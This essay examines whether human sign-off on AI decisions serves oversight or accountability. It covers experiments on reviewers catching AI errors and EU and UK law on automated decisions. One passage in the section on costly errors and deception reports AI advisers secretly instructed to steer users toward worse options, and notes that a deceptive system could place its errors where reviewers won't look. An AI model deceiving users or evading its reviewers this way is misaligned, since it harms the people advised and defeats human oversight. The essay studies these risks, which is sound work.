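None of this shows that people want human sign-off in order to have someone to blame. Participants are told about something bad that has already happened and asked who was at fault, which they can answer even if they would never have asked for a human beforehand. Blaming a car's owner more also doesn't show that they are glad to have an owner to blame.

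Arnestad and colleagues did ask one group what they wanted before anything had gone wrong. They offered 97 Americans a choice between two autonomous cars, one of which had a manual mode and cost 10 percent more. Most wanted the manual mode, even though they had read that autonomous cars had a better driving record and arrived sooner.

The people who preferred the manual mode seem to have wanted to stay in control. Neither oversight nor accountability explains their preference very well. If they believed what they read, they had no reason to expect the manual mode to make them safer, and it is hard to see why they would pay extra to become easier to blame. The experiment didn't measure the preferences of people the car might hit, who have the most reason to want somebody accountable.

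### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares some human operators to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In an automated system, the human nearest the controls can take the blame, which protects the technology and its designers.

One of her main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was draining cooling water, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator, so they relied on an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident but kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it primarily on "human error".

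Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's or the manager's. She sees the same pattern in accidents involving airline pilots and the safety driver of a self-driving Uber car.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no radiation. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have known anything was wrong unless patients complained of pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Her comparison is consistent with the experiments on manual modes, in which people put more blame on humans who seemed able to act.

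This supports a serious objection to human sign-off, that it can satisfy the public's wish for someone to blame while treating the signer unjustly. Sign-off may also suit the organisation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a "human in the loop" shifts liability to users and contractors while AI providers disclaim responsibility for harm.

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth shows how hard it can be to judge human sign-off from outside. Killoran and Park (2026) report in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that families accuse the company of using an algorithm to deny patients care that their doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision. Those reviewers may have exercised real judgement, but a company whose reviewers approved everything the algorithm recommended could give the same answer.

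### Accepting responsibility in advance

Defenders of human sign-off can reply that a signer who agrees to take the blame is not a victim. In 2015, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that military commanders accept blame in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding their rank.

But a careful commander or bank clerk doesn't become guilty by agreeing to take the blame, and a careless commander deserves blame whether or not she agreed to take it.

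In *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, Maximilian Kiener (2025) defends a less demanding idea called strict moral answerability, which holds that people can owe others an answer for harm even if they weren't at fault. Kiener argues that people might take on this responsibility by choice, as they do when they make a promise. On this view, someone who signs off on an AI decision accepts a duty to explain what happened and perhaps to apologise, but doesn't accept guilt.

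Such an agreement seems fair if the signer makes it freely, is paid for the burden, and has real power over the system. Suppose the bank offers a senior loan officer a higher salary to answer for its AI system. She can test it, limit how many files it handles, and switch it off. She can't check every refusal, but it isn't unjust to expect her to find out why the baker's application failed, tell the baker, and stop the mistake from happening again.

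The reply fails for the second clerk. A clerk who would lose the job for not signing hasn't agreed freely, and an ordinary wage doesn't compensate for the risk of public disgrace. More money wouldn't solve the problem, because a clerk who can't see the data behind a refusal can't explain it to the baker, let alone prevent the next one.

Even the loan officer's agreement can become unfair if the bank keeps updating the system, because she may end up answering for one very different from the one she accepted. So she needs to be able to withdraw, or at least to refuse an update she hasn't had time to test.

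Her agreement shouldn't excuse anyone else, either. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. If several people are responsible at once, the officer can accept responsibility without reducing the bank's or the developer's. But the public may not see it that way, since people in the car experiments blamed the machine or its manufacturer less when a human could have stepped in. The public may also overestimate what the officer could have done, just as participants blamed car owners for not using a manual mode when there was no time to use it. To treat her fairly, the bank should make clear to the public, before anything goes wrong, what she can and can't control.

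## Studies of whether human reviewers catch errors

A bank that wants its loan officer to answer for an AI system needs to know how much she can do about its mistakes, and so does anyone who wants human sign-off to catch errors. Several recent experiments measured how often reviewers reverse wrong decisions, right ones or both. The reviewers did worse than most people who demand human sign-off would probably expect.

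### How a careful reviewer can add errors

The accuracy of decisions after review depends on three numbers:

- *e*, the share of the AI system's outputs that are wrong
- *c*, the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and puts right
- *f*, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns

The errors that remain are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones she added:

error rate after review = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

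Suppose the bank's system decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 of them wrong. The clerk catches half the errors and overturns 2 percent of the correct decisions. She misses 50 errors and adds 18 of her own, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to 6.8 percent.

Now suppose the bank buys a better system that gets only 10 applications wrong. The same clerk, working as well as before, catches 5 of the errors but overturns about 20 of the 990 correct decisions. That leaves about 25 errors, compared with 10 without her.

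Review reduces errors only if the clerk removes more than she adds, so *e* × *c* must exceed (1 − *e*) × *f*. Rearranging gives a break-even error rate of *f* / (*c* + *f*). For this clerk it is 0.02 / 0.52, or about 3.8 percent.

| AI system's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 6.8% |
| 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% |

As the system's own error rate approaches zero, the error rate after review approaches *f*, which is 2 percent here. Cutting the system's error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent hardly helps the bank's customers, because most of the remaining mistakes are the clerk's. For review to reduce errors overall, a clerk who catches half the system's errors would have to overturn fewer than one in 200 correct decisions at the 1 percent rate, and fewer than one in 2,000 at the 0.1 percent rate.

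A clerk who approves everything catches none of the system's errors and overturns none of its correct decisions, so the error rate stays the same. A conscientious reviewer who is only fairly good at spotting errors will raise the error rate if the system is accurate enough, because they will overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones.

The bank could also send the clerk only the doubtful files. Suppose the system with the 1 percent error rate can pick out the tenth of files that contains half of its errors. It is wrong on 5 percent of those files, which is above the clerk's break-even rate. Reviewing only those files would cut the overall error rate very slightly, to about 0.94 percent, while reviewing every file would raise it to 2.5 percent.

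A bank can't work out *c* and *f* from how often its clerks overrule the system, because a clerk who reverses 5 percent of refusals may be reversing the wrong ones. A regulator judging whether a review is meaningful would therefore learn more from these two rates than from the number of reversals.

### Forty-eight doctors and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told the participants that the system had been 96 percent accurate in tests, but they had set it up to get steadily worse. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

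On the first ten recordings, the AI was 90 percent accurate and the doctors' final answers were 81 percent accurate, so review almost doubled the error rate.

The AI made one mistake in these ten recordings. To end up at 81 percent accuracy, the doctors must have overturned about 10 percent of the AI's correct answers if they all missed that mistake, or about 21 percent if they all caught it. Either figure is far above the 2 percent in the loan example.

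The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, so the doctors' score of 58 percent is also the share of errors they caught. That is only 8 percentage points above what they could have expected from guessing at random.

If the doctors also caught 58 percent of errors at the start, they overturned about 16 percent of correct answers there. Their break-even rate was then about 22 percent, meaning they would improve on an AI system only if it was wrong more often than that. This estimate is rough because the doctors may have caught a different share of errors when the AI was mostly right. Schlicker and colleagues had also mismatched the sound and the picture in the last block, as an extra clue that something was broken. But the estimate fits the two middle blocks, where the AI was right 60 and 50 percent of the time and the doctors did better than the AI.

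Doing better than a bad AI system is a low standard, though. In the last three blocks, the final answers were less accurate than the ones doctors gave without AI.

Half of the doctors had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it, so we know how they did without help. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing and often propose it as a remedy for automation bias. It didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the doctors who answered first scored 52 percent, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Some of the doctors who answered first changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's.

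Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 doctors mentioned that the system had got worse, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly. The doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI, even though their unaided accuracy hadn't declined. They seem to have taken their disagreements with the AI as a sign of their own mistakes. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96 percent accuracy may have encouraged this.

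Eighteen of the 48 participants were still students, though experience made no difference to the results. Participants also had only a recording and a few facts about each patient. Real systems rarely fail this fast, and a subtler failure would probably be even harder to notice.

These doctors had many of the advantages that defenders of human review ask for. A commentary by Davy van de Sande and others, summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, sets conditions for effective review much like those of Crootof and colleagues: knowledge, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene. The doctors had read about the AI's training data and test results, could replay each recording as often as they liked, and could overrule the AI at will. The conditions may well be necessary, but meeting them wasn't enough here.

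Doctors can improve an AI system's diagnoses. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which ChatGPT made an initial diagnosis and doctors then gave a second opinion. Together they did better than either doctors or ChatGPT alone. When the doctors went first and ChatGPT gave the second opinion, the results were worse than ChatGPT's own. Doctors may be able to add more to a full diagnosis than to a ten-second judgement about a heart sound. *c* and *f* therefore depend on the task and procedure, and aren't facts about humans in general.

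### Mistakes that look like correct answers

Sele and Chugunova's participants mostly preferred an algorithm's advice to a human's. The researchers also tested what people do when they can change the advice. The 292 participants, many of them students at a technical university in Zurich, predicted how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test. They knew nine facts about each teenager, such as favourite subject and family background, and could take an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. Some participants had to submit the estimate as it was, and others could adjust it first.

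Letting people adjust the algorithm's estimates made them more willing to use it. They chose it 73 percent of the time when they could make changes and 66 percent when they couldn't. But their changes made the predictions slightly worse, increasing the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

That loss is tiny. It is more worrying that people adjusted only 60 percent of the estimates with the largest errors, compared with 64 percent of those with smaller errors, and that they changed the worst estimates by less.

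A likelier explanation than carelessness is that the participants knew only what the model knew. They earned more for accurate predictions, and they changed 63 percent of the estimates. But a teenager who does far better than her nine facts suggest looks the same as every other teenager with those facts, so the participants couldn't tell where the biggest errors were. A doctor who knows that her patient refuses blood transfusions is in a much better position, because she has information that the system lacks.

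The participants still wanted human monitors afterward. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, they answered 75 on average, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Sele and Chugunova suggest that people may not know that monitoring reduces accuracy, or may be willing to give up some accuracy to have it.

A preference for human adjustments would point to a wish for something besides catching errors, such as accountability, only if people knew the adjustments added errors. These participants probably didn't know, because nobody told them how accurate their predictions were, and the ones who could make adjustments were more confident in the result. This makes it hard to infer motives from surveys, since people who only want errors caught may keep asking for a human who adds them.

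Some errors are much easier to catch than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. In reality the researchers had written the figures themselves and planted several kinds of error:

| Planted error | Share of the time people caught it |
|---|---|
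| A misspelt or invented number, such as one with two digits swapped | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | about 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but people had to understand them to see the problem. Judging one correct figure also required specialist knowledge of two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21 percent of people accepted that figure, so *f* was 79 percent for that table.

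As AI systems improve, they will presumably stop swapping digits before they stop misreading rules. If so, the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are worst at catching, and *c* will fall along with *e*. The table of error rates after review kept *c* at one half, so its rates would be too low.

Beck and colleagues tested whether extra work discourages checking. Half of the participants had to type in the right number whenever they rejected the AI's, and they rejected fewer numbers and missed more errors than the others. Beck and colleagues stress the missed errors, but the extra work also prevented many wrongful rejections. Participants who had to type in corrections judged 68 percent of the numbers correctly, compared with 66 percent for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. Making it harder to correct the AI lowers both *c* and *f*, so it does least harm,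 and may even help, when the AI is usually right.

The same caution applies to their finding that people who are sceptical of AI make better checkers. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so suspicion helped, and accepting every figure would have scored only 43 percent. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so they might be the worst checkers of a system that is right 99 percent of the time.

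A high rate of agreement between reviewers and a machine is hard to interpret for similar reasons. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) discusses RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff agree with it 96.8 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of its predictions that a prisoner will reoffend come true. This could mean that the review is nominal, but even a very good reviewer would agree with the system most of the time if it rates most prisoners as low risk and is usually right about them.

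An organisation can use Beck and colleagues' method to find out what its reviewers contribute. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends that companies plant known errors among the files and measure how many their reviewers catch. This would give a bank an estimate of *c*, provided that the planted errors are as subtle as the system's real ones. If they are easier to spot, such as a few swapped digits, the bank will overestimate *c*. To estimate *f*, it would also have to check a sample of the decisions its reviewers overturned.

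### Experts who repeated the machine's arguments

Many decisions have no single right answer, so nobody can count the errors a reviewer caught. People who want a human to make such decisions usually want that person's judgement. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whose judgement decides these matters when an expert works with an AI agent. Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Herdagdelen was on its fellows programme.

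*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which 50 professional analysts were asked to evaluate an advice scheme for a fictional farming cooperative with the help of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. Each analyst had to make four choices about method, each between two reasonable options, and then recommend whether to expand or end the scheme. For example, an analyst could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per dollar of operating costs. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

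On the four choices about method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Many had views of their own, but those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed than if it agreed.

The effect on the final recommendation was less certain. The agent's preference for expanding or ending the scheme moved recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant. However, the coin flips together correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one.

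Going along with the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were defensible, and an analyst with no strong view about hectares and dollars could sensibly accept a good argument. So the study measures deference, and can't show that these experts would have missed an error. The agent also helped with the technical work. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it, and the AI-assisted ones took less time. A minor flaw in the procedure is that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, as KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports.

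The analysts' later written answers matter more for accountability. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

These analysts could have fluently given the explanations that accountability, in Bovens's sense, requires. A manager who heard those explanations could not have known that a coin flip had settled most of the choices, and might have taken their quality as proof of independent judgement. Accountability would have appeared to work, but nobody would have learned where the decisions came from.

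The researchers suggest that agents should present the strongest arguments on both sides, or ask for the user's view first. The heart-sound trial gives some reason to doubt that asking first would help, since committing to an answer didn't protect the doctors. Hearing both sides might work better, though an agent that favours one option could still make that side sound stronger.

Expertise seems to help reviewers catch errors, but experts may finish less work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent had done, and they finished less of the test. With only 20 people, this is suggestive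 at best, but if the pattern holds, employers who reward finished work would discourage checking.

### Whether people who must answer check better

If Bovens is right that accountability also prevents mistakes, making the bank clerk accountable would make her a better overseer, so the two reasons for wanting human sign-off, oversight and accountability, would be linked in practice.

The classic evidence comes from *Accountability and Automation Bias*, which the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000. Their participants performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Some overlooked problems because the aid hadn't flagged them, and others followed the aid even though more reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants who were held accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer of these errors.

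The effect may not hold for professionals. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, making trained pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them accountable, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but that could be because careful people tend to feel accountable.

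The recent experiments with AI test the idea only indirectly. Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a bonus of 75 pence for finishing among the most accurate 10 percent, and it made no meaningful difference. A small bonus is a weak substitute for accountability, since participants didn't have to explain anything and couldn't lose anything. Still, one explanation Beck and colleagues consider is that people were already doing their best and the task was too hard.

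That explanation suggests that accountability could help when reviewers are able to find an error but don't check for it. Higher stakes can get someone to look at an instrument she ignored before, but if she doesn't understand an accounting rule, she will miss the error however much she fears the consequences. Skitka's participants could correct the aid by consulting information in front of them, and so can a clerk who can open the baker's file. If the clerk can't see the data, holding her accountable adds a penalty without adding any oversight.

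The clerk's decisions also depend on what she is held accountable for. If she expects blame for every error she misses and none for reversing a sound decision, she has a reason to reverse whenever she is in doubt. That would raise both *c* and *f*, and if the system is accurate, the second effect could easily be larger. If she can always excuse herself by saying she followed the system, she has a reason never to reverse anything. Holding her accountable for both kinds of mistake would give her better incentives, but the bank would have to find out afterwards which of her decisions were right.

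Accountability and oversight are probably linked when errors come from inattention and the reviewer has the means to find them. To learn whether the link holds in other cases, researchers would need to test reviewers who check a current AI system's work and know they will have to defend their decisions.

### Costly errors, shared errors and deception

The formula counts all errors equally, which can be badly misleading. A patient may die if a dangerous heart murmur is missed, whereas a false alarm may only mean an afternoon spent getting a scan. The clerk who reviewed the 1 percent system removed 5 errors per 1,000 decisions and added about 20. Her review would still do more good than harm if the errors she removed were, on average, more than four times as bad as the ones she added. That is quite possible in medicine, so a review that lowers accuracy may be worth keeping.

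People also tend to miss the same errors, which a single catch rate doesn't show. Two clerks who each catch half of the errors would together catch three-quarters if their mistakes were unrelated. But if both overlook the errors that take an understanding of the rules to spot, the second clerk adds little. Organisations can fail together in the same way. According to IT之家, the researchers behind the farming experiment warn that if many teams use one model with the same preferences, their agreement may look like a consensus when it is one model's output repeated.

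The AI system's errors can also cluster. A system that is wrong 1 percent of the time over a year may be wrong half the time in the week after a faulty update. The clerk would do more harm than good in an ordinary week, but in the bad week she would cut the error rate from 50 percent to 26 percent. This is the best argument for keeping a human reviewer beside a very accurate system, though it assumes that she still catches half of the errors when they multiply. Most of the doctors in the heart-sound trial never noticed the change. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect such failures, because they can monitor patterns across many patients, and so may need to share the accountability.

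Deliberate deception is harder to deal with, because a deceptive system would put its errors where the reviewer was least likely to look. The share of accidental errors she catches would then not reliably predict the share of deliberate errors she would catch.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and others in which 233 people rated options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some of the advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold, and shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions. Between 76 and 87 percent of people still described them as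 helpful.

These were ordinary people making choices for themselves, and a trained reviewer who had been warned about deception might do better. But the bank couldn't find out by planting errors in its files. Even if its clerks caught nearly all the errors, the bank would learn only how well they catch mistakes that nobody designed to get past them.

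## Laws that require a human in the decision

Lawmakers began requiring human involvement long before anyone had tested how well people catch an AI system's errors. *From digital rights to international human rights* (Shany, 2023) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that banned certain decisions about human conduct based solely on automated profiling. The European Union (EU) adopted a version in 1995, and since May 2018 its main rule has been Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

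### Article 22 and the "token gesture"

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the baker's loan is a typical case.

The bank may still leave the decision to a machine if that is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. When the bank relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the customer give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A bank can therefore comply either by involving a human before the decision or, where one of these exceptions applies, by providing one afterwards to customers who ask.

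The preamble treats errors mostly as a technical problem. Organisations should minimise the risk of errors by using sound statistical procedures and correcting inaccurate data. Human intervention is listed separately, with the rights to express a view, get an explanation and challenge the decision. This suggests that the drafters wanted the human mainly to hear and answer the customer, although a successful challenge also corrects an error.

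In *Should we ban automated decisions?*, Adams-Prassl (2025) finds that EU legislators gave similarly mixed reasons. They wanted to protect people's ability to influence decisions about them and to stop decision-makers from handing their responsibility to a machine.

Human involvement under Article 22 must be more than "a token gesture", according to guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 and Adams-Prassl reproduces. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If a bank clerk, for example, routinely signs off on the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as fully automated and the bank hasn't avoided Article 22.

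The clerk with forty seconds for each file fails this test. The doctors in the heart-sound trial would probably pass, since they had the same recordings as the AI and could freely overrule it. Yet they made its answers worse when it was working well. The guidance can be used to identify reviews that are only nominal, but it sets no standard for how many errors a reviewer must catch or may add.

In another area of EU law, the reason for requiring a human is plainly to catch errors. Adams-Prassl quotes a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on the automated analysis of phone and internet records, in a case brought by the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net. The court held that because such analysis always has some margin of error, a person must re-examine each positive result before the authorities act against anyone.

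### A credit score that counted as a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the CJEU had to decide who makes a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the details secret and said that its business partners made the decisions.

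The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases. The score therefore played a "determining role", and SCHUFA couldn't avoid the rules by pointing to the bank's later decision.

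Much of the court's reasoning is about accountability. If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to tell her. The judges wanted to close this gap in her protection. They also mentioned errors and discrimination among the risks that Article 22 addresses.

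A lender may follow a score almost every time because the score is good, so a high rate of agreement proves as little under this test as it did for the prison staff in Catalonia. A bank might even encourage its clerks to overturn more decisions, including sound ones, to show that the score doesn't determine the outcome.

Adams-Prassl thinks the ruling added to the confusion about Article 22. He reports that courts and data protection authorities across the EU had already contradicted one another about when a decision is based "solely" on automated processing.

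### The drivers Uber dismissed

Eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, another court examined what Uber's human reviewers actually did. Uber had accused several drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, notes that the drivers lost a lot of income and had no personal contact with the company. Uber had also told them the decision was final, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

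The drivers went to court for information about how Uber had reached its decisions. Uber replied that humans had been involved. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence and found that the human reviews were only a symbolic act, as the EU agency Eurofound reports in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The judges also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information that would help explain the decisions.

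To win this case, the drivers had to show that no human had really made the decision and that they were therefore entitled to an explanation. They didn't have to prove that the fraud accusations were false. So the ruling is more useful to people who want an explanation than to people who want fewer mistakes, though a driver who learns why Uber suspected him has a better chance of showing that the company was wrong.

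EU legislators have since gone further for people who work through apps. Under the Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. Companies can no longer rely on a contract or the worker's consent to automate such decisions. But the provision itself does not define a human decision, so courts may again have to deal with reviewers whose role is only symbolic.

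### Britain's new rules and an old duty to inquire

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but Parliament replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Four new articles, 22A to 22D, now do its work:

- **Article 22A** defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, so a token signature still doesn't count.
- **Article 22B** restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.
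- **Article 22C**, in force since 5 February 2026, sets out what organisations must provide when they automate a significant decision. They have to tell the person about it, let her make representations and contest it, and let her get a human to intervene.
- **Article 22D** gives ministers the power to make more detailed rules, including on which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

UK organisations can now automate most significant decisions without needing one of the EU's three exceptions. Shortly before the law changed, Adams-Prassl said in Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss* that people in the UK would "no longer have a general right to a human decision". They mostly keep a right to involve a human after the decision is made.

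It is hard to say whether the new rules suit the public. In the British permit experiment, losing the right to appeal bothered people more than having no human in the decision, which fits the rules well. But the American job seekers valued a human decision far more than an appeal. Article 22C also falls short of full accountability in Bovens's sense. The human who intervenes can be an employee of the same bank, and the article doesn't require anyone to face consequences for a wrongful refusal.

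Public bodies also have an older duty to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. Judges cite a 1976 case for this rule. In it, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against an education secretary who had ordered the council in Tameside, near Manchester, to reorganise its schools.

*AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, applies this duty to councils that use AI. A council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where the key data came from or how good it was. If the second clerk worked in a council's benefits office, a claimant could argue that she had broken the Tameside duty by signing without knowing what the recommendation was based on, and could use her signature as evidence against the council.

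The duty to make adequate inquiries is a better test of sign-off than counting signatures, because it concerns what the official knew when she decided. But it doesn't apply to a private bank, and courts usually let the public body judge how much inquiry is enough, unless no reasonable body could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. An official can also inform herself properly and still approve an error.

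Claimants may find it hard to prove what an official knew. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, writes in *AI and Public Law* (2025) that courts reviewing government decisions rely mainly on written evidence and don't ordinarily order public bodies to disclose documents. He expects challenges to automated decisions to need more experts, more cross-examination and sometimes access to the code. He also wants judges to be careful with reasons that officials give after a decision. The farming experiment supports that caution, because its analysts fluently justified choices that an AI agent had steered.

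Sales describes another old rule, more about accountability than knowledge. When Parliament gives a decision to a particular person, that person generally can't hand it to someone else, partly because that would let them "shuffle off responsibility". Courts once found that a Home Secretary had broken this rule by acting as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. A minister who approves whatever an algorithm recommends might break the rule in the same way, even if its recommendations are right.

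### What the EU's AI Act expects of an overseer

The EU's AI Act is mainly about safety, and its rules on human oversight are much closer to the wish to catch errors than to the wish for someone accountable. The rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

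Companies that develop these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can do six things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the bank:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for loans |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it handles irregular incomes badly, and notice a sudden rise in refusals |
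| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a confident recommendation can be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know how much risk a given score represents |
| Decide not to use the system | Assess an unusual application by hand |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Approve a loan that the system would refuse |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Halt all refusals until someone has fixed a fault |

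*Article 26*, also on the European Commission's site, requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. The organisations must also keep the systems' logs for at least six months, which could help someone find out later why a decision went wrong.

Neither article explicitly covers how much time an overseer should have, although "support" could include it. They also don't set a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch, or require anyone to plant errors to measure the share caught. A bank might satisfy an inspector with training certificates and a stop button even if its clerks missed most of the mistakes.

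According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law site, the drafters assumed that overseers have "almost superhuman capacities", so oversight may become "an empty shell". The heart-sound trial partly supports this worry, because most of the doctors didn't notice that the AI was failing. A clerk who sees one file at a time would find it hard to notice a rise in refusals across the whole bank.

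But Article 14 doesn't generally require someone to approve each decision. The bank could give the task to a small team that monitors error rates and can stop the system, which is close to what *Constitutive vs. Corrective* calls oversight.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This sign-off is meant to catch errors, and separate checks should make the second person less likely to simply repeat the first one's mistake. But EU or national law can waive the double check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

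None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed weren't ready. The new dates are as follows:

| Kind of high-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for credit assessment or hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by EU product safety rules, such as those in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
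| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

The National Law Review warns organisations against treating the delay as a general pause in European AI regulation. However, a system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. A bank that installs a loan system in 2027 and makes no significant changes to its design could therefore avoid the oversight duties for years, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to its decisions.

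### Scholars who would give up the right

The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the case for a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considered four kinds of justification and found that none of them supports it:

- **Accuracy.** Machine-learning tools often make fewer mistakes than people do. The city of Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective tool for finding defective water pipes under pressure from residents, and the human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate.
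- **Participation and reasons.** Officials make many important decisions, such as stopping someone in the street, without giving reasons. A defendant may find a human court as baffling as an algorithm.
- **The quality of the decision process.** Critics say that machines don't reason about a case or treat people as individuals. Huq thinks that human decisions differ less from machine decisions in these respects than people suppose.
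- **Harm to others.** Automated decisions may have bad effects on society at large, but Huq doesn't think this justifies a general right to a human either.

In passages quoted in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq also questions the argument from dignity. He says it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger quickly judge your flaws, and that some people might prefer a machine that doesn't look down on them.

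Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects privacy, equality and due process. A credit system is well calibrated if its predictions match what happens. For example, about 10 percent of the applicants it gives a 10 percent risk of default do default. Huq argues that if a machine is flawed, people are owed a better one, and that a human reviewer may be a poor substitute.

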